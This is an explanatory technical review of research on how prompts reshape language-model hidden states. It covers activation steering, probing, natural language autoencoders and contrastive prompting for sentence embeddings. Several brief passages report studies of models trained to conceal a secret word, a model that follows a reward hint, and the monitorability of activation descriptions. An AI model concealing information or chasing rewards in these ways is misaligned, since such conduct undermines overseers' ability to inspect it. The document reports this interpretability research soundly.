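Here mᴬ and mᴮ are the average hidden states under the two prompts, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D scales each number in the hidden state separately, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. The shift, in the first row of the table, adds mᴮ − mᴬ to every hidden state. This is ordinary difference-in-means steering at a strength of 1, where the contrasting texts are the same items under two questions.

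Each map's score was the share of the squared change between the prompts that it explained on held-out items. The shift explained the largest share; it dominated in the early layers and remained substantial throughout. The affine map added the next-largest share, then rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. These additions came mainly in the middle and late layers. The nonlinear map's figure is a lower bound because its network, g, had only one hidden layer of 512 units.

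In early layers, the shift explained less in OPT-2.7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, than in Llama-3 and Qwen3. In late layers, it explained more in BLIP-2 than in the other two image models.

The maps partly carried over to other wordings and texts. In Llama-3, maps fitted with reworded questions about emotion predicted the hidden states under the original question almost as well as maps fitted on the original, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision this was true mainly of the deeper layers. Maps carried over less well to another dataset than to another wording. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less in Llama-3's deeper layers. Transfer from the passages to the stories worked better.

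### Replacing one hidden state with its mapped version

To test whether the maps capture what drives behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model on new items under prompt A. At one layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state with its mapped version and let the model write its answer. For comparison, they also patched in the real hidden state from prompt B. The shift alone moved many answers towards prompt B, and each richer map improved the answers further. Matching the geometry took a richer map than the shift. Separate scaling improved the match with the target table, but the affine map was the first to come close to the real prompt B state. The nonlinear map added a smaller gain.

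Separate scaling stretches the individual numbers of the hidden state after the rotation, while an affine map can stretch the hidden state along any direction, including one for emotion that is spread over thousands of numbers.

Asked for the capital of France, LLaVA-OneVision answered "paris" for each of seven photographs in the published examples. After a shift towards the counting question at layer 22, it answered "two" for all seven, so the shift changed the kind of answer from a city to a number but did not make the number depend on the photograph. After rotation with uniform scaling, it gave five different counts, and its answers matched those from the real prompt-B state on five of the seven photographs.

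The rotation is also the same for every picture, so the counts must have come from information already in the last token's hidden state or from the image tokens, which the later layers can still attend to. A shift did better when the original question was whether there were people in the image. It then matched the real prompt-B state on four of the seven photographs, perhaps because that question had already brought information about people to the last token. In Qwen3-VL, however, the model still answered "yes, there are people" in all five published examples when the same shift was applied at layer 27, while the affine map produced a count in each.

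Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map is a good approximation to the effect of an instruction. Their evidence covers replacement only at one layer and at the last token, and none of their prompts contained worked examples or long contexts. The fitted map also calls for some caution because, for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix M has nearly 17 million entries, and the largest datasets had about 1,500 items to fit them on. Testing on new items guards against overfitting, but a regression also tends to leave out whatever it cannot predict about an item, and this alone could make the groups look tighter.

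### Why a shift cannot regroup the items

The first row of the table has a short proof. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the hidden states of two items, and add the same vector v to both:

(hᵢ + v) − (hⱼ + v) = hᵢ − hⱼ.

The difference is unchanged, so its length is too. This holds for every pair, so the distance table at that layer and any silhouette score based on it stay the same. Rotation also preserves lengths, and uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number, which changes neither the rank correlation nor the silhouette score. Cheng and Kriegeskorte left both maps out of their geometry comparison for this reason.

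Suppose a hidden state holds just two numbers, one for emotion and one for topic, and the model has been asked about topic:

- sad story about work: (0, 0)
- joyful story about work: (1, 0)
- sad story about travel: (0, 4)
- joyful story about travel: (1, 4)

The two stories about work are 1 apart, while the two joyful stories are 4 apart, so the stories group by topic. Adding (10, 3) to all four doesn't change the distances between them. Grouping them by emotion requires stretching the first number and shrinking the second. For example, multiplying the first by 4 and dividing the second by 4 puts the joyful stories 1 apart and the stories about work 4 apart.

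The proof applies to any steering vector added to every text at the same strength. Such a vector can make all the stories more joyful, but it cannot bring the hidden states of the joyful ones closer together at the layer where it is added. This limit does not apply to methods that compute a new vector for each input, because v then differs between i and j.

Any regrouping that follows a fixed shift must therefore come from later layers. For example, a neuron in the next feed-forward block might pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. If it receives −3 from a sad story and −1 from a joyful one, it outputs 0 for both. If the steering vector raises both inputs by 4, they become 1 and 3, so the neuron now passes on the difference of 2 and adds different amounts to the two hidden states. Normalisation also affects the hidden states unequally, because it divides each one by its own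 size.

A shift changes the cosine similarities between items but not the distances between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but are as far apart as before. A researcher who compares items by cosine similarity could mistake a shift for a change in how the model groups them.

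### Does a relevant prompt make a property easier to read?

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, found that prompts related to a task did not consistently make it easier for a probe to read the answer than unrelated prompts did. One might expect a gain if, for example, a question about sentiment arranges reviews by sentiment. They tested GPT-2 and two older models trained to fill in missing words, BERT and RoBERTa. Their prompts included five for each of four tasks: detecting toxicity, sentiment and topic, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also used five strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and a condition with no prompt. They trained the probes on the resulting sentence embeddings, which were mostly averages over all tokens.

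On the toxicity and film-review datasets, BERT's scores generally rose with any prompt, including random ones, while GPT-2's fell. RoBERTa's rose or fell depending on the dataset. BERT gained more from relevant prompts than from random ones on these two datasets, but on topic classification, even relevant prompts didn't significantly improve its scores.

In a control experiment that parallels the proof above, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy ran the comment and the instruction through BERT separately and averaged the two embeddings, so neither could influence the other inside the model. For a given instruction, averaging halves the values in every comment's embedding and shifts them all by the same vector. The probe scores for toxicity were then almost identical under every prompt, between 60.47 and 60.49 at the last layer. A probe can absorb the shift by moving its threshold and offset the halving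 with larger weights, so the prompt has to interact with the text inside the layers to make a difference.

These results can be consistent with those of Cheng and Kriegeskorte, though they seem to conflict, because a probe can compensate for any affine map that loses no information, while a distance table cannot. If a prompt stretches the hidden states tenfold along the sentiment direction, the probe can use a weight a tenth as large and classify just as well, but the distances between reviews that differ in sentiment grow. A prompt can thus arrange reviews by sentiment without making sentiment easier for a probe to detect.

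The studies also differ in which hidden states they use. One mostly averages over all tokens, while the other takes the last token. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's models had only a few hundred million parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. They note that their findings may not extend to larger, instruction-tuned models.

### Describing hidden states in words

All of these measures require the researcher to choose a property or interpret a list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained models to describe hidden states in sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives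 only the description and predicts the hidden state. Both are trained to minimize the squared distance between the original hidden state and the prediction.

The two parts first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, after which they explained 30–40% of the variance in hidden states. Further training raised this to 60–80%; always predicting the average hidden state would score 0%. The descriptions also became more informative during training, for instance revealing a user's occupation or gender where the context implied it.

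A description that reconstructs a hidden state well can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can hold enough information to identify a hidden state while giving a false account of what the state does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise objects that users treat the reconstruction score as a test of faithfulness, though nothing in the training enforces faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found many false details. For a text on Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that doesn't appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer's output may also reflect the input text more than the model's processing of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)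 cites evidence that the publicly released versions largely summarise their input.

Steering is a stricter test of the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one predicted hidden state from the other. Adding the difference at the line break made the model end on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This method also turns a pair of auxiliary texts into a steering vector, but it uses a trained network instead of the frozen model.

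Another experiment makes it less plausible that the vector in the rhyme experiment only made the word "mouse" more likely. The model was asked for an odd number, but a hint in its instructions implied that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The edit didn't include the answer, so the description had apparently captured something that the choice of number depended on.

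In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give an example of information that a model holds but doesn't use when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text. As training continued past the first 100 steps, the descriptions revealed less about a book's period and about the methods behind Qwen's mathematical answers, even though the reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a hidden state and explaining it.

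Bazzani and Mossing also added steering vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 and checked whether their verbalizer's descriptions named the concepts. Although the verbalizer was trained on layer 24, it named the concept more reliably from the hidden states at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24. The later layers evidently transform or partly remove an injected concept, making it harder to recognise.

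The difference between two hidden states can also be described in words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. For most of the trained models, a description of the difference revealed the word.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues did the reverse, training a model to take a direction in the residual stream and write text that produces hidden states pointing that way. Akar's suffix search has a similar aim but starts over for each target, while this model learns the task once. Its reward is the highest cosine similarity between the given direction and the hidden states the frozen model computes for the text. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the frozen model.

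De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether such texts reveal what a steering vector stands for. They built difference-in-means vectors for 334 concepts, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. A judge model was given eight generated texts for each vector and picked the matching concept from ten options. It was right for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 92.8% when given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, 85.6% when given text written by the steered model, and 61.4% when given the best-matching passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens. This suggests that most of these vectors point towards something recognisable, even though the steered model's own text doesn't always show it. But picking from ten options is easier than naming a concept unaided, and a text can align with a direction without revealing everything the direction does.

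De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried the method on directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many separate features. The method failed on 29% of the features related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those related to topics. A steering vector for an output format may therefore be harder to interpret this way than one for a topic.

### Can a model notice an injected vector?

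Asking the model whether its hidden states have changed would be simpler still. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes tell when a researcher had injected a vector for a concept into their hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the models may have been reacting to anything unusual. In Lindsey's experiment only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model that noticed only that something was odd would have given the same answers as one that noticed the injection.

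Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the models could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on normal trials and detected a fair share of the real ones, much as Claude had. But they also reported an injection on many of the trials where the prompt described an obsession and nothing was injected.

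Adding "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option did not help. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three. These models' reports cannot show whether a concept came from the prompt or from an injected vector.

In related experiments, researchers sort texts into two classes by the hidden states they produce in a model, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to classify new texts. Researchers had taken success at this task as evidence that the model could inspect its own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple probes did as well using only the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so one could predict the labels from the words of the text.

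Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of intervention apart, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection. But success after training wouldn't show how the model did it. They point out that a rule that reports tampering whenever a hidden state has an unusually large norm could detect injections reliably without the model monitoring its own states.

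## Can a contrasting prompt change which part of a text's meaning is stored?

Steering usually aims to change what a model writes. With sentence embeddings, the output is the hidden state itself, which a search engine or clustering program compares with others. Embeddings are therefore convenient for testing whether a second prompt can change which part of a text's meaning a hidden state holds.

### Asking for a text in one word

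In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can attend to the whole text. But the model uses that token's hidden state to predict the next word, which may have little to do with what the text means. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, got around this with a prompt they call PromptEOL, in which X stands for the text:

This sentence: "X" means in one word: "

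The best next word is now a one-word summary, so the hidden state at the final quotation mark should contain the information needed to predict that word. This hidden state serves as the embedding, and the model doesn't have to generate the word.

The phrase "in one word" is essential. Jiang and colleagues found that without it, the model tends to begin a long explanation, and the hidden state is often closest to the token "The", which could start an explanation of anything. With it, the hidden state for "A jockey riding a horse" is closest to a token for "equestrian". They saw a similar effect in BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using the template `This sentence: "X" means ___.` When they removed the full stop after the blank, BERT's score on a set of sentence pairs fell from 73.44 to 33.89. They think the full stop had signalled that only one word was missing.

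These scores come from semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks, in which people have rated pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. The score measures how closely ranking the pairs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings matches ranking them by the human ratings, with 100 for perfect agreement. On seven STS datasets, Meta's LLaMA2-7B averages 47.06 when the embedding is the mean over all tokens, and 70.03 with PromptEOL.

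Better wording raises the score further. In *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models*, Zhang, Chang and Li (2024) test a prompt called Pretended CoT, which starts with "After thinking step by step" although the model writes out no reasoning. It scores 76.86. Their Knowledge prompt, which starts with a statement that the main subjects and actions usually carry the essence of a sentence, scores 77.14. MetaEOL, from *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), averages the embeddings from several prompts written for different tasks. It scores 75.96 and takes about eight times as long as PromptEOL.

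### Contrastive Prompting step by step

Cheng and colleagues argue that even these prompts leave too much unimportant information in the embedding. Their method, Contrastive Prompting, asks for the unimportant part separately and subtracts it:

1. Put the text into the auxiliary prompt, which reads: The irrelevant information of this sentence: "X" means in one word: "
2. Run the model on it as far as the attention block of an early layer, such as the fifth, and keep the last token's attention output vector, v_aux.
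3. Put the same text into the main prompt, run the model to the same block, and take the last token's attention output vector there, v_main.
4. Compute the contrast vector, v_main − v_aux, and rescale it.
5. Put the result in the place of v_main and let the main run continue. The embedding is the last token's hidden state at a much later layer, usually the 27th of 32.

Suppose v_main is (3, 4, 0) and v_aux is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting v_aux from v_main gives the contrast vector (2, 4, 0), which can be rescaled in two ways. The first is to multiply it by a fixed strength α, and α = 2 gives (4, 8, 0). The second is to restore the length of v_main. That length is 5 and the contrast vector's is about 4.47, so multiplying by 5/4.47 gives about (2.24, 4.47, 0). The two results differ only in length.

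A third option, which Contrastive Prompting doesn't use, is to remove only the projection, the part of v_main that lies along v_aux. Here that part is (3, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 4, 0). This clears the auxiliary direction completely, however long v_aux is, whereas the result of subtraction depends on that length. Subtraction leaves 2 in the first position here, but if v_aux were (5, 0, 0), it would overshoot zero and give (−2, 4, 0).

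The strength α also works differently from the one in the basic edit, h' = h + αv, where 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged. Here 0 would delete everything the attention block contributes at the last token. Let a_main and a_aux be the updates that the output matrix would produce from the two attention output vectors. Since multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, the method changes the last token's hidden state by

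α(a_main − a_aux) − a_main = (α − 1)a_main − αa_aux.

At α = 1, this only subtracts the auxiliary update. At α = 2, it subtracts the auxiliary update twice and adds an extra copy of the main update, so a better score could be due to the amplification as well as the subtraction.

The unimportant information remains in the model after this edit. The edit changes only one layer's contribution to the last token's residual stream, which still holds the output of all earlier layers. The hidden states of the other tokens are unchanged, so attention blocks in later layers can retrieve the same information from them again.

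### How much of the gain comes from the contrast?

With a fixed α, Contrastive Prompting raised PromptEOL's average score on LLaMA2-7B from 70.03 to 75.27. Restoring the original length did about as well, at 75.20. The stronger prompts gained much less. Pretended CoT rose from 76.86 to 77.45, and Knowledge from 77.14 to 77.56. Averaging the embeddings from those two prompts scored 78.23 without the contrast and 78.68 with it. PromptEOL with the contrast still scored lower than either stronger prompt without it, so adding a few words of instruction improved the score more than the subtraction did.

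Most of PromptEOL's gain of 5.24 points comes from reading the embedding at an earlier layer. Cheng and colleagues read their embedding at layer 27, but they took the baseline of 70.03 from earlier work that read it after the last layer. The last layers mainly prepare the prediction of the next word and tend to give poorer embeddings. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured PromptEOL at layer 27 without any intervention and got 74.88. By that measure, the earlier layer accounts for 4.85 points of the gain and the contrast for 0.39. The paper also reports 77.23 for Pretended CoT, which cuts its gain to 0.22, and 77.14 for Knowledge, which matches the baseline Cheng and colleagues used and leaves its gain at 0.42.

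The contrast seems to have some effect of its own. When Cheng and colleagues read the hidden states for the Pretended CoT and Knowledge prompts at a range of middle and late layers, the contrast helped at every layer they tried, and more at the deeper ones. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Lin's group, compares PromptEOL with Contrastive Prompting, both at the final layer. The contrast raised the average score on nine similarity datasets from 66.35 to 67.50.

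The benefit doesn't carry over reliably to other models. Lin and colleagues tested it on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which also covers search, clustering and classification. The contrast raised PromptEOL's average score from 44.57 to 45.57 on LLaMA2-7B, the model on which Cheng and colleagues had tuned it. It lowered the average from 43.54 to 43.38 on LLaMA2-13B and from 46.25 to 45.79 on Mistral-7B. A new search for the best layer and strength might reverse these losses, but the method would then need tuning for every model.

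### Layer, strength and wording

Cheng and colleagues chose the layer and the strength on a development set of sentence pairs. Of layers 3 to 7, layer 5 worked best for PromptEOL and layer 7 for the two stronger prompts. Because layer 7 was the end of the range, they also compared layers 6, 7 and 8 on three other datasets with the Knowledge prompt. They report that layer 7 was best on all three, but on one dataset their highest single score was at layer 8 (74.81, against 74.24 at layer 7). The differences are mostly small. At α = 3, for example, layers 6, 7 and 8 scored 65.57, 67.16 and 66.78 on the 2012 dataset.

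As the strength increased from 0.5 to 4, scores first rose and then fell, with the best results at a strength of 2 for PromptEOL and 3 for the others. On the three other datasets, the best strengths were 4, 4 and 2.

Which part of the layer was edited mattered more. Changing the attention output vector raised the Knowledge prompt's score on the development set by 0.78, changing the whole layer's output raised it by 0.70, and changing the feed-forward block's output raised it by only 0.10. This makes sense if the useful difference between the two runs lies in the information the last token receives from the sentence, since only the attention block moves information between tokens.

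The next test kept the Knowledge prompt and varied what the auxiliary prompt asks for:

| Auxiliary prompt asks for | Change in score |
|---|---|
| the descriptive term | +0.65 |
| the redundant information | +0.58 |
| the irrelevant information | +0.43 |
| the background | +0.29 |
| the primary entity or relation | −0.21 |
| the sentiment | −4.66 |

In Cheng and colleagues' results, the wording of the auxiliary prompt matters little as long as the request stays roughly the same. The first four prompts all ask for what matters less, and the method is not sensitive to the choice among them. Over all six, the scores span 5.31 points, about eight times the largest gain, so the paper's conclusion that the method is not sensitive to the auxiliary prompt is too broad.

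The 4.66-point loss from the sentiment prompt is some of the better evidence that an auxiliary prompt's content matters. If subtracting a vector from any similar prompt had the same effect, the sentiment prompt would not have done unusual harm. The result for the primary entity is harder to explain. If subtraction removed whatever the auxiliary prompt asks for, removing a sentence's main entity or relation should greatly lower the score on a test of overall meaning, but the score fell by only 0.21 points. The two prompts have almost the same sentence structure, so structure can't explain the difference. Perhaps the sentiment vectors were longer or pointed in a more damaging direction, which comparing the vectors' lengths and angles could show.

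Differences of a few tenths may not mean much here. The request for irrelevant information gained 0.43 in this test, but apparently 0.78 in the comparison of places within the layer, with the same main prompt and development set.

### Decoded words and missing controls

Cheng and colleagues examined the edit's effect by decoding the embedding into the next tokens it makes most likely. For the sentence "It is the first named storm to develop in the Caribbean in December," the top token with the Knowledge prompt alone was "It" at 7.5%, and "Dec" had 2.2%. After the contrast, "Dec" led with 10.9%, followed by "St" with 5.7%, and "First" and "Car" were also in the top eight. "Dec", "St" and "Car" are evidently the beginnings of "December", "storm" and "Caribbean". For "The rule - When in doubt throw it out!", the probability of "Throw" rose from 3.6% to 20.7%, while "Do" and "When" dropped out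 of the top eight.

The change is in the intended direction, but two sentences are a small sample. "It" also remained among the top eight next words for the storm, at 4.6%. A good next word doesn't necessarily mean a good embedding, since the similarity tests compare whole vectors.

Several controls would help show why the scores improve. The most obvious is to subtract a random vector of the same length as v_aux. Another is to multiply v_main by α without subtracting anything, which would separate the effect of amplification from that of contrast. The variant that restores the vector's original length already partly separates them, since it does almost as well without making the vector longer.

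The most informative control would be to subtract the same average auxiliary vector from every sentence's vector. Part of v_aux comes from the prompt's wording and is much the same for all texts. Subtracting this shared part changes the cosine similarities used in the STS tests, so the scores could rise even if the method removed nothing specific to a sentence. If the average vector worked as well as each sentence's own, the second run for every sentence would be unnecessary. Using the auxiliary vector of a different, randomly chosen sentence would test the same thing.

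### Contrasting a prompt with itself

Two reviews can agree about the product but disagree about its quality, so whether their embeddings should be close depends on what the user wants to know. The PonTE prompt (Yamada and Zhang, 2025) lets the user name the aspect, or condition: `Express this text "X" in one word in terms of the emotion: "`

In *Focusing Condition*, Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting embeddings still contain a lot of general information about the text. Their method, Self-Contrastive Steering, removes some of it without a second prompt. At one layer, the model computes the last token's attention output vector twice, first normally and then with the scores of the condition's tokens set to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them zero weight. The method also renumbers the positions of the later tokens to close the gap. Subtracting the second vector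 from the first should leave what the condition added. The method multiplies this difference by α, replaces the original vector with the result, and lets the run continue.

Contrastive Prompting has to run a new prompt through several layers, but here the extra work is a single attention computation. On tweets, each text took 69 milliseconds with the method and 70 without it.

The second vector still contains some information about the condition. The mask applies at only one layer, and the last token has already attended to the condition in all the layers below. The punctuation after the condition has also attended to it, and the last token can still attend to that punctuation. This may be one reason to edit at an early layer. The best layers were 3, 4 and 7 on the three clustering datasets.

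On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the average score over seven datasets from 42.3 to 45.6. Scores rose from 39.9 to 45.5 for grouping tweets by emotion and from 34.8 to 37.0 for grouping Amazon reviews by star rating. A variant that removes only the projection averaged 45.3, so the simpler subtraction did at least as well. Most of the improvement over a generic prompt, however, comes from naming the condition in the prompt. PromptEOL, which names no condition, averaged 22.7 on the same datasets, so naming the condition adds 19.6 points and steering adds another 3.3.

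Cheng, Qian and colleagues ran a useful control that Contrastive Prompting lacks. They strengthened attention to the condition without the subtraction, which gave 42.4, almost no improvement, so the subtraction must do something that extra attention doesn't. However, they searched for the best layer and strength separately for each dataset, which favours the method over a prompt with nothing to tune. Tuning doesn't seem to explain the whole gain on the tweets, where steering at any layer from 1 to 8 gave at least 42.7, compared with 39.9 without steering. For star ratings, steering at layer 1 or 2 did slightly worse than no steering.

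Models without instruction training gained the most. On three of the datasets, the plain LLaMA3-8B's average rose from 17.4 to 28.0, while the instruction-tuned version's rose from 34.5 to 40.0. Steering seems to partly offset the plain model's difficulty in following the condition, but the steered plain model still did worse than the instruction-tuned one without steering.

One decoded example shows the condition taking effect. The text describes one row each of green, glazed and chocolate donuts, and the condition is "the rows". Before steering, the top token was "Rows" at 13.1%, and "Don", presumably the start of "Donuts", had 5.6%. After steering, the top token was "Three" at 42.3%.

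Cheng, Qian and colleagues also report that the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without the condition fell from 0.95 to −0.17 on one dataset, which they take as a sign that the method removes general information. But much of the fall follows from the subtraction itself, whatever the vectors represent. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.95, their difference has length √(2 − 1.9), or 0.316, and its dot product with the subtracted vector is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. The new cosine similarity is therefore −0.05/0.316, or −0.16. The better scores on the datasets are much stronger evidence.

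### Removing the language of a text

Sometimes the unwanted part of an embedding is known in advance. In multilingual search, for instance, it is the language, because a sentence should be close to its translation. *Steering beyond Language* shows that when PromptEOL was used with LLaMA2-7B, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation in 36.2% of comparisons.

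The remedy in that paper, paired-residual subspace removal, uses translations as its auxiliary texts. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers, and two sentences have these states in English and French:

- first sentence: English (5, 2), French (1, 2)
- second sentence: English (6, 7), French (2, 7)

The average over the two languages is (3, 2) for the first sentence and (4, 7) for the second. Subtracting each average from its own pair leaves the paired residuals, which are (2, 0) for English and (−2, 0) for French both times. The meaning has cancelled out, and the languages differ only in the first number. Setting that number to 0 in the original vectors gives (0, 2) for both versions of the first sentence and (0, 7) for both versions of the second, so each sentence now matches its translation. This also erases a difference between the two English sentences, whose first numbers were 5 and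 6.

The real method does this with 1,500 sentences in 15 languages. At each layer it collects all the residuals and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the 14 directions b₁ to b₁₄ that capture most of their variation. It then removes the last token's projection onto these directions:

h' = h − (h·b₁)b₁ − … − (h·b₁₄)b₁₄

In LLaMA2-7B this happens at every layer from the 17th to the last. The researchers chose 14 directions, one fewer than the number of languages, because scores on an English benchmark peaked at around that number. Once found, the directions can be reused for any text, which avoids the second run that Contrastive Prompting needs for every sentence. Unlike adding a fixed vector, removing directions can change the distances between texts.

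With PromptEOL on LLaMA2-7B, the method raised the average score over 208 tests in 18 languages from 43.8 to 51.1. Scores also improved in the eight languages that were not used to find the directions. The gains were largest in finding translations. On BUCC, a benchmark for this task with four language pairs, the score rose from 44.25 to 97.13. Adding the method to Contrastive Prompting raised the same 208-test average from 44.8 to 51.6, so the two are compatible, though Contrastive Prompting contributes little.

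This study also has the kind of controls that are missing for Contrastive Prompting:

| Change to the hidden states | English benchmark | BUCC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.82 | 44.25 |
| remove random directions | 46.80 | 43.13 |
| remove directions found from each language's average | 50.00 | 90.91 |
| remove directions found from mismatched translations | 52.34 | 95.73 |
| remove directions found from correct translations | 54.62 | 97.13 |
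| double the part along those directions instead | 24.16 | 0.06 |

Random directions had almost no effect, and strengthening the language directions ruined the embeddings, so the choice of directions matters. Mismatched translations gave most of the gain, so correct translations matter less than the method's name suggests. The English gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the starting layer and the number of directions using the same benchmark they used to measure it.

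Removing language also helps when every text is in English. *Steering beyond Language* suggests this is because language variation distorts the arrangement of meanings even within one language. A simpler explanation is that all English embeddings share a large "English" component, which makes any two of them look similar. Without it, differences in meaning count for more. The scores by type of task fit this explanation fairly well. Search, which ranks texts by similarity, rose from 12.64 to 27.11. Classification, where a trained classifier can ignore a component that all texts share, rose only from 75.50 to 77.72. Subtracting the average English embedding from each text's embedding would be an easy way to test this explanation.

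### Adding context instead of subtracting

Some methods are based on a different explanation of the problem, which is that a token's hidden state can't include information from later words. In "The little dog is chasing a cat", for example, the hidden state at "dog" can't contain anything about the cat. The summary at the last token is therefore based on incomplete hidden states.

*Token Prepending* (Fu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) puts a placeholder token in front of the text. Between the early layers, up to about the eighth, it replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the last token's, which is a form of patching within a single run. In the next layer, every token of the text can then attend to a rough summary of the whole. PromptEOL's scores support the explanation that access to this summary helps. It scored 77.19 with the placeholder before the text and 75.54 with it after the text,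 where the text's tokens can't attend to it.

ReverseEOL doesn't touch the hidden states at all. Lin and colleagues run the model a second time on the text with its words in reverse order ("cat a chasing is dog little The"), in a prompt that calls it a reversed sentence, and average the two embeddings. In the second run "dog" comes after "cat" and can attend to it. The methods compare as follows on the STS tasks, all with embeddings from layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B:

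| Method | With PromptEOL | With Pretended CoT | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 74.88 | 77.23 | none |
| Contrastive Prompting | 75.27 | 77.45 | about 15% more layers to run |
| Token Prepending | 77.19 | 77.54 | up to 4% more time |
| ReverseEOL | 78.69 | 79.79 | 96% more time |

ReverseEOL nearly doubles the running time, but its gains are several times larger than those of Contrastive Prompting and extend to other models. On Mistral-7B, ReverseEOL raised the MTEB average from 46.25 to 50.43, while Contrastive Prompting lowered it. Averaging two embeddings doesn't fully explain the gain. On the STS tasks, averaging PromptEOL with Knowledge, both on the text in its normal order, gave 77.56, and averaging PromptEOL with a version of the text in random order gave 76.74. These results suggest that missing context is a bigger problem for general-purpose embeddings than leftover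 stop words. ReverseEOL represents the text more fully, but it can't isolate one aspect of it, which Self-Contrastive Steering is designed to do.

If training data are available, soft prompts do much better than any of these. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors placed in the input like token embeddings. In *PromptEmbedder*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to produce five such vectors from a task description, then insert them before the text in a larger frozen model's input. They trained the small model on about 200,000 examples of texts that belong together and texts that don't.

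Tsai and colleagues' method raised Mistral-7B's score from 48.86 with PromptEOL to 65.23 on the English benchmark that *Steering beyond Language* also uses. Removing the language directions gained about 8 points on the same benchmark with LLaMA2-7B, from a similar starting score. An ordinary soft prompt, with one fixed set of vectors for all tasks, reached 63.64, and fine-tuning Mistral with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reached 66.32. Tsai and colleagues came within about a point of fine-tuning without changing the larger model's weights or editing its hidden states partway through the layers. Moving the trained prompts to a different large model still requires some labelled data to fit a matrix that translates the vectors.

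## Does an injected vector reproduce the effect of the prompt it came from?

A sentence embedding is a single hidden state, but an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and an instruction in the prompt may affect each one differently. A steering vector made from that instruction usually adds the same numbers at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much this difference matters.

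### Prompting written as a change to hidden states

Heyman and Vandeputte first have a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, for example one that asks for flattery. They then run the model on the same question and the same answer without the instruction. At a given layer, they subtract one run from the other at every token i of the answer:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

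Both runs process the same answer, so the difference between their hidden states at token i, Δᵢ, comes from the instruction. Adding Δᵢ to the uninstructed hidden state gives the instructed one exactly. Prompt steering can therefore be written as activation steering with a separate vector for every token. But adding every exact Δᵢ at one layer wouldn't fully reproduce the prompted run, because the attention blocks in later layers would have no instruction to attend to.

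Ordinary steering replaces all these vectors with a single αv. Heyman and Vandeputte state two assumptions that would justify this:

- **One direction:** every Δᵢ is a multiple of the same vector, so Δᵢ = cᵢv.
- **Equal size:** Δᵢ has the same length at every token.

If both hold, cᵢ is the same number α everywhere, and the instruction does just what a constant steering vector does.

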